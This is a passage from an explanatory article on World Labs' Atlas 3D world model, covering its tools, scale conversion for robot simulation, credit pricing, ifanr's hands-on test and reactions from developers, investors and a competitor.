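These comments relate to a wider disagreement about whether AI systems should build explicit 3D descriptions at all. Vincent Sitzmann, an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects such descriptions to become much less important. *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* (Woods, 2026) cites an article in which Sitzmann predicted that computer vision in its present form would soon disappear. Researchers still adapt models to separate tasks such as tracking points, outlining objects and reconstructing scenes, but Sitzmann argues that world models skip these intermediate steps and directly solve a much more general problem.

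The profile dates from April, so it isn't a judgement of Atlas. Atlas fits his argument only in part. In World Labs' test, Atlas, a general model, had a lower average error than five specialized reconstruction models, which is the kind of result he predicts. But Atlas also produces intermediate descriptions of a scene, such as depth maps, point clouds and splats, and developers who use ordinary physics simulators still depend on them.

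A developer of an augmented-reality design app for iPhones wrote in johnsutor's thread that world models reconstruct spaces well but are bad at producing geometry people can edit. The app's users want surfaces with dimensions they can change, not meshes. In a design program, a kitchen wall might be a rectangle 4 metres wide, and a user can lengthen it by typing 4.2. In a splat scene, the same wall is thousands of separate ellipsoids, and nothing in the file marks them as one wall. The developer asked whether Atlas provides this kind of structure and got no answer.

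Others in the thread wanted to try Atlas. One reader, who makes products for museums and travellers, asked for access. Another had used World Labs' first model and found it quite limited in reconstruction quality and the types of input it accepted. That reader thought Atlas looked like a big breakthrough, if it worked as advertised. Nobody in the thread described using Atlas.

### The tools World Labs released

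World Labs introduced Frameboy, the real-time version, on November 5, and a week later it opened Atlas to everyone through a web app and a developer interface (API). The web app has four tools, which the table lists based on ifanr's description.

| Tool | What the user provides | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Viewfinder | One or more photographs or generated images | New views, video or a splat scene |
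| Chisel | Text, pictures, documents, web pages or 3D models | A scene of simple shapes, which Atlas turns into finished images or splats |
| Relight | A splat scene | The same scene with new lighting and shadows |
| Splats to Mesh | A splat scene | A textured mesh for game engines |

Chisel partly addresses the complaint about editing. The user, or an AI agent acting for them, first lays out walls and furniture as plain blocks, and Atlas then generates the materials, light and detail on top. If the sofa is too far from the window, the user can move its block instead of asking for a new picture. This works for invented places, but it doesn't convert a reconstructed kitchen into walls with editable dimensions.

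Two of the four tools help with robot simulation, though none is dedicated to it. Splats to Mesh produces surfaces for collisions, and Relight lets a developer vary the lighting. World Labs also lists an API and a connection to the 3D program Blender. Atlas scenes have become easier to use in Blender. Version 5.3, which Rubloff's site covered in mid-November, opens PLY and SPZ splat files without an add-on, and Viewfinder exports both formats.

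For robots, a scene's scale matters as much as its format. In a developer FAQ that covers Marble, World Labs explains that exported splats use arbitrary units instead of metres. The API returns two numbers for the conversion, a scale factor k and a ground offset g. A point with coordinates x, y and z, where y is the height, becomes

(k · x, k · y − g, k · z)

If k is 2 and g is 0.4, a countertop at a height of 0.65 units is placed at 2 · 0.65 − 0.4 = 0.9 metres. Such a factor could replace the step in NVIDIA's tutorial where the user enlarges the kitchen by eye. But a factor based only on pictures is an estimate, so a robotics team should still check it against one real measurement.

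### What it costs

World Labs charges in credits. New users get 10,000 of them free, and ifanr reported the following prices:

| Action | Credits | What 10,000 credits buy |
|---|---|---|
| Generate one frame in Viewfinder | 50 | 200 frames |
| Generate a full set of views in Chisel | 160 | 62 sets |
| Create a complete splat scene | 5,000 | 2 scenes |
| Use Chisel's AI agent | 10,000 per million output tokens | 1 million tokens |

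The free credits cover two splat scenes only if the user generates no extra frames, which might be possible for someone with plenty of kitchen photographs. Someone with a single photograph has to generate other views first, and 20 of them cost 1,000 credits. That brings the first scene to 6,000 credits and leaves too few for a second.

*World Labs Atlas for 3D world creation* (Foroudian, 2026) reported that World Labs hadn't published a full price list outside the platform. The article repeats two prices from other sources, $5 for a full splat scene and $0.50 for a minute of real-time exploration, but warns that neither is confirmed. If the first is right, 1,000 credits would cost $1 and a single frame would cost 5 cents.

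These prices make exporting a scene far more attractive for robot simulation than generating every view. In Viewfinder, the 300 colour images for one minute of driving would cost 15,000 credits, three times as much as a complete splat scene. Generating them one after another, at about one minute each, would take five hours. The splat scene takes about 15 minutes to create, and the robot can then drive through it as often as necessary on the developer's own computer.

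Real-time generation is cheaper per image but still expensive for training. A policy that needs 150 million images would use about 167,000 minutes of it at 15 frames per second. At the unconfirmed price, this would cost roughly $83,000, not including computing for the policy itself. Large customers may pay less through the API, which World Labs bills separately from the web app, at least for Marble.

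### ifanr's hands-on test

The most detailed account by a user came from ifanr on November 13. Its reporter successfully registered with a Chinese phone number and advised readers to choose the United States or Canada as their region to avoid problems later.

The reporter describes Viewfinder as the quickest way to start. A user uploads a picture, which appears as a frame hanging in an empty 3D space, then moves the virtual camera and asks for an image from the new position. Turning the camera in place isn't enough, because it produces no parallax, the shift between near and far objects that the software uses to estimate depth. After collecting enough frames, the user can make a video or a splat scene.

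ifanr didn't try to rebuild a real place, for which Viewfinder accepts up to 64 inputs. It started its two main trials from a drawing and a sentence, and ran both in Chisel.

The drawing was an AI-generated imitation of a notebook doodle with a small house, a large tree, a smiling sun and a winding path. Chisel first turned it into a more realistic reference picture. An AI agent then built the scene out of plain shapes, added doors, windows and signs, and chose camera positions. It also fixed parts that floated or cut through each other. The user could give it further instructions, such as to add a late-night food stall.

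For the other trial, the reporter asked for an alley in the hillside city of Chongqing on a rainy night, with steep stone steps, old apartment blocks, neon signs, washing lines and a train running through a building. Atlas produced a reference picture in about a minute. The agent, which runs on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, then worked for about 30 minutes through a plan of six steps:

1. It divided the buildings into simple volumes.
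2. It placed nine cameras.
3. It built the railway and the distant buildings.
4. It added balconies, window bars and corrugated awnings.
5. It hung 15 neon signs and the washing lines.
6. It checked each camera for anything blocking the view.

As it worked, the agent found that one of the railway's piers was hanging 8.25 metres above the ground and corrected it. It also lowered the nearer buildings to give a clear view of the train. The finished scene had 38 stone steps, five apartment buildings on each side and a train of three cars. The reporter chose a dark blue, rainy style for 160 credits and received 12 views at once, with neon reflections on the wet steps and T-shirts on the lines.

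The result is impressive for a one-sentence prompt and half an hour, but Gemini did much of the work. It counted out the steps, placed the buildings and found the floating pier, while Atlas made the reference picture and turned the plain shapes into finished images. The trial is good evidence that Atlas can follow geometry that another program supplies, but it can't show how accurately Atlas recovers geometry by itself, because Gemini had already provided it.

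The reporter's test also couldn't show whether the model reproduces a real place. The article's heading for this part is about rebuilding a Chongqing hillside town, but the reporter supplied no photographs of one, and there was no real alley to compare with the result. A scene that contains every item in the prompt is good enough for a film set or a game, but someone checking a reconstruction of their own street would have to compare it with the street itself, for example by counting the steps.

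ifanr's appears to be the only detailed press test so far, and no outlet seems to have published a comparable trial with photographs of a real building. World Labs' own site doesn't fill the gap. Its home page still describes the projects in its community showcase as work that people made with Marble.

### Investors, employees and a competitor

ifanr quoted Martin Casado, who called the release the biggest step in 3D generation and reconstruction since generative AI took off. Casado is a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an early investor in World Labs, so his praise isn't independent. He had also interviewed Fei-Fei Li and Yunzhu Li about the SceniX acquisition in July, in a conversation that World Labs lists among its company news.

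Two of the uses in ifanr's article came from World Labs employees. Ian Curtis, a designer, combined Atlas with Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 and three.js, a library for drawing 3D graphics in a browser, to make a world that users can walk through in first person. Ben Mildenhall explained that in this approach a coding agent builds the rough geometry and Atlas generates the final look, because producing fine visual detail through code alone is still expensive. World Labs offers connections to the coding agents Codex and Claude Code for the same purpose.

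ifanr notes that making a game with Atlas still requires someone to write the rules of interaction, program the characters and check the exported objects. Foroudian is similarly cautious about business use, recommending Atlas for ideas, visualisation and early production until users know more about its costs and the quality of its meshes. Foroudian also says robotics teams could benefit, for example by making synthetic environments to train a robot's perception, but describes no trial of this.

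The sharpest criticism after the release came from Hang Chu of Viggle, which makes a rival model called JST-2. He published a side-by-side comparison and argued that JST-2 generates 3D content directly, while Atlas first generates views and then needs extra steps and time to rebuild them as splats. Chu has an interest in the comparison, but ifanr also reported the extra time, putting it at about 15 minutes per scene. That delay would bother a designer who wants to try ten versions of a room in an afternoon, but it would matter little to a robotics team running thousands of simulated attempts in one kitchen, which would care more about whether the counter is at the right height.
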